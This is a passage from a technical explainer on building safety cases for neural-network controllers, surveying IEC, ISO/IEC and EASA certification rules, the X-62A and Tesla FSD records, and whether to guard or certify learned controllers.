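Each test or proof supports a narrow statement about the loop, for example that x stays in range on a particular model for five seconds. Before the controller goes into service, someone has to judge whether these statements together justify using it. Engineers usually present the grounds for that judgement in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The National Academies give the example of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim.

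The hazard analysis supplies the claim that a hazard won't occur, and the constraint puts this claim into numbers. The safety case then has to identify what enforces the constraint and what evidence shows that the enforcement works on the real plant. There are often gaps between these steps. For example, a correct proof about the −3 law doesn't support a limit on x if nobody has measured the actuator's strength.

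### One branch, written out

Suppose a network on the small plant has learned to command −3x. The sensor may be wrong by up to 0.05, and disturbances may move x by up to 0.1 per step.

The claim is that if x is between −1 and 1 when the controller is switched on, it stays in that range.

One step from anywhere in the range always ends inside the range, so no number of steps can lead out of it. The −3 law alone brings x = 1 to 0.8. The sensor error can change the command by 0.15, which adds 0.015 to the next x. The network's error of up to 0.05 adds up to 0.005, and the push adds 0.1. The next x is therefore at most 0.92.

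The evidence has to support six assumptions, and the claim fails if any of them is wrong by enough:

| Assumption | Evidence | Where the claim breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Without control, x grows by 10% a step | Steps measured on the real machine under its heaviest load | With 20% growth, the next x can reach 1.02 |
| Each unit of command moves x by 0.1 | Actuator tests on the same machine | At half strength, the next x can reach 1.06 |
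| The reading is within 0.05 of the true x | Calibration records and comparison with a separate sensor | If the sensor sticks at zero, x grows from 0.5 past 1 in about eight steps |
| The command is within 0.05 of −3 times the reading, for all readings from −1.05 to 1.05 | A verifier's result for the installed weights | If someone retrains the network and it now commands −2x, the next x can reach 1.015 |
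| Pushes are at most 0.1 per step | Records from similar machines in the worst conditions | With a push of 0.2, the next x can reach 1.02 |
| A new command arrives at every step | Time stamps from the installed computer under full load | If the command is zero for one step at x = 0.95, the next x is 1.045 even without a push |

A reviewer who checks the rows one at a time can miss a failure, because all six assumptions share a margin of 0.08. Growth of 14% would raise the limit on the next x from 0.92 to 0.96, pushes of 0.13 would raise it to 0.95, and network errors of 0.2 would raise it to 0.935. Each change fits within the margin on its own, but together they would allow x to reach 1.005, which is more than the margin allows.

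An engineer could add a second branch, in which a safety filter keeps x in range whatever the network commands. The claim would then no longer depend on the network's accuracy. But if the filter uses the same sensor, actuator and plant model, the second branch also depends on the other five assumptions, so a stuck sensor invalidates both branches.

### Evidence about the steps and about the behaviour

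Most of the evidence in the table is product evidence, which concerns how the controller and its plant behave. Process evidence concerns how people built the controller, and includes design reviews, version control and records of the training data.

The case for product evidence is that careful work can still produce a dangerous controller. One early proposal for certifying neural networks consisted largely of requirements for team management and coding, and did not explain how they made a network's behaviour safer. A team could meet such requirements and fully document its plant model, but still deliver a network that commands −0.5x because the model is wrong.

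Supporters of process evidence can reply that product evidence is never complete. Testing alone can't show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough, and proofs cover only a model of the system. Product evidence also relies on good process. A proof about one set of weights doesn't apply if a technician installs a different set, and a test score means little if test examples leaked into the training data. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology, recommends strict control of versions and changes, covering data and third-party code as well as the network. It also warns that AI methods differ so much from those in conventional safety standards that developers will need alternative safety arguments.

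Process evidence is most useful when it supports a particular assumption. For example, a version record helps show that the verifier checked the installed weights, but a certificate that the team completed a training course supports nothing in the six rows.

### What the rules allow in late 2026

In 2006, IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software, allowed neural networks in safety-critical systems only at safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the lowest of four levels. For a system in continuous use, SIL 1 permits up to one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, while SIL 4 permits at most one per 100 million hours. Industry mostly kept networks in advisory roles, where a person or another system made the final decision.

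The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The third edition of Part 1, which clarifies how the standard applies to AI, is still in development, and voting on it closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). In June 2026, IEC registered the final text of Part 3, which covers software, for approval.

BSI's draft *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* sorts AI software into classes by how well safety methods can deal with it. Existing methods are sufficient for class I, class II needs additional ones, and class III has no adequate methods yet. The draft covers class I, and also class II if developers meet the requirements of a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It doesn't cover class III software, but it allows engineers to assign a safety integrity level (SIL) to the hardware that runs such software. A reviewer therefore shouldn't treat a computer's SIL as a rating of the neural network running on it.

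The companion document builds on ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It offers guidance, whereas TS 22440 is meant to set requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry at Germany's standards body, DIN, engineers are to use those requirements together with existing functional safety standards. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed its comment period in April 2026. A separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, supplements the existing safety standards for road vehicles.

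Civil aviation sets more explicit limits. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) assigns each hardware or software item a development assurance level from A, for items whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02), EASA said it would initially accept no machine-learning component containing level A or B items. For unsupervised learning, where the training data have no correct answers attached, it would accept only level D. The paper left reinforcement learning to a later issue, so it gave no route to approval for controllers trained that way, such as the satellite's.

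EASA (2026) has since released a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August 2026. The paper is non-binding guidance that applicants can use to prepare for approval.

EASA's formal rulemaking is narrower. In November 2025 the agency published NPA 2025-07, a proposal containing detailed specifications, which it intends as aviation's response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary by the drone-regulation site 120magl, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work under their supervision, but excludes systems that learn in operation and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would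 apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

Two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are also writing a process standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to their slides (2025), it will apply only to level C and below. It covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. The slides gave June 2026 as the target publication date, while EUROCAE listed the document as a draft due by the end of 2026.

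Both aviation documents therefore exclude networks that learn in service, such as the ones NASA flew on its F-15. The scope statements for the new IEC 61508-1 and TS 22440-1 do not explicitly include or exclude them. A developer would have to show that such a network belongs in class I or II, which would require evidence about every set of weights it could learn.

### The record in the air and on the road

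Experimental and military flights follow different rules, so learned controllers have flown aircraft that civil rules would not let them control. In April 2024, DARPA reported 21 test flights by AI agents on the X-62A between December 2022 and September 2023. Some were mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. Safety pilots aboard could switch the agents off, but DARPA said they never needed to during the dogfights.

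The flights showed that learned agents could fly a fighter through demanding manoeuvres under supervision, but not that the agents have a low failure rate. Even 21 flawless flights by one unchanged controller would be consistent with a failure rate of 13% per flight, and the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of these flights. DARPA's statement about the safety switch covers only the dogfights, and DARPA isn't an independent source because it runs the programme. The flights DARPA announced in July 2026 still carried a pilot who could take over.

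Cars provide far more hours of use but a less clear record. In version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which most customers received in 2024, Tesla replaced much of its hand-written driving code with a network trained end to end, from camera images to driving commands. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. The drivers had reportedly been using the software in sun glare, fog or dust. In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation after reports of cars running red lights and entering lanes for oncoming traffic.

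NHTSA had grounds to investigate whether the software detected poor visibility and responded to it, but opening an investigation is not a finding that the software is defective. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, before customers had version 12, so it is not evidence about the end-to-end network.

The suspected failures also differ from the unstable loops described earlier. A camera blinded by glare is a perception problem. A car may enter the wrong lane because of a perception or planning error, even if it follows the planned path smoothly and accurately. In a conventional design, investigators can compare the recorded objects, the planned path and the steering commands to find where the error began. An end-to-end network may not produce these records, so investigators may have to replay the camera images with controlled changes to find the cause.

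### Guard the network or certify it?

Regulators and engineers disagree about whether a network should ever have final authority over a hazardous command. The cautious position is to keep the network advisory or put a simple, conventional safeguard around it. The UK's Military Aviation Authority supports this approach for now. In *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025), it concludes that it can't yet prescribe how to resolve the assurance problems of AI without "architectural mitigation", meaning protection elsewhere in the system's design. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers black-box systems unsuitable.

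A guard is attractive because engineers can verify it by established methods. An advisory role is even simpler, but it works only if a person has time to decide. It therefore suits a network that proposes a route, but not one that must stabilise an aircraft many times a second.

One argument for certifying the network itself is that some tasks have no simple guard. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) identifies perception in poor visibility and the prediction of optimal flight paths as problems that conventional engineering can't readily solve. If a camera network is the only source of the aircraft's position on the runway, a guard that relies on this position will share the network's errors. Guards can also interrupt safe operation, and they protect only against hazards that someone has specified. Certification would require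 evidence about the network's own behaviour, and that evidence could reduce the need for guards to intervene.

According to the National Academies, formal proofs of robustness cover only narrow classes of disturbance and don't scale to large vision networks, which leaves testing as the main evidence of robustness.

When a controller uses a few reliable measurements and its plant is well understood, a guard with its own sensor is the better starting point. Engineers can prove what the guard does, and they can still verify the network so that the guard rarely has to intervene. The case for a guard is much weaker when the network interprets camera images, because the guard may have no independent way to measure the danger. The lack of a guard is then a reason to restrict the system's use rather than accept weaker evidence about the network.

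EASA's framework combines both approaches, pairing assurance of the learning process with safety measures for the risk that remains when developers can't fully explain the network. Aviation engineers can normally give a component a lower assurance level if an independent component backs it up. For now, EASA rules this out for items inside a machine-learning component, so a check built into that component can't justify a lower level for the network.

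### Questions for a reviewer

EASA (2026) suggests questions that Asia-Pacific aviation authorities can ask applicants about intended use, data, human oversight and monitoring after deployment. The table covers the same topics for neural controllers and adds questions about the feedback loop.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What may the controller do, and under what conditions? | A written statement of its task and permitted states, loads and weather, including prohibited uses |
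| Does every hazard have an enforced constraint? | A hazard analysis that links each hazard to a numerical limit and to the component or person that enforces it |
| Do the training data cover the states the loop reaches? | A comparison of the training data with states recorded while this network was in control |
| What happens just outside those data? | Runs or calculations that start beyond the edge, and the furthest state from which the plant recovers |
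| Is the loop stable on the real machine? | Eigenvalues at the equilibrium with the measured delay included, and tests of large deviations with the actuator at its limits |
| How often could it still fail? | The number of independent runs, the failures among them and a comparison of test conditions with those in service |
| What do the proofs cover? | The proved property, its time limit and its assumptions, with hardware measurements checked against the predicted states |
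| Is the installed network the one that engineers tested? | Matching digital fingerprints of the weights, and test results from the installed computer with its actual rounding |
| What protects the plant if the network sends the worst possible command? | Tests that force this command at the worst moment, and a list of sensors, models and power supplies that the guard shares with the network |
| How much does the network depend on its guard? | Simulated runs with the guard switched off, and counts of interventions with it on |
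| Can a person take over in time? | Measured reaction times, including those of distracted operators, compared with the shortest time from a warning to the hazard |
| Can the weights change in service? | A technical lock on the weights, or a proof that covers every permitted change and every sequence of changes |
| Who will notice if the plant changes? | A monitor that compares predicted with measured steps, a threshold for action and a named person who can withdraw the controller |
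| What happens after an update? | A list of the claims that the update affects, with new test results and proofs for each |
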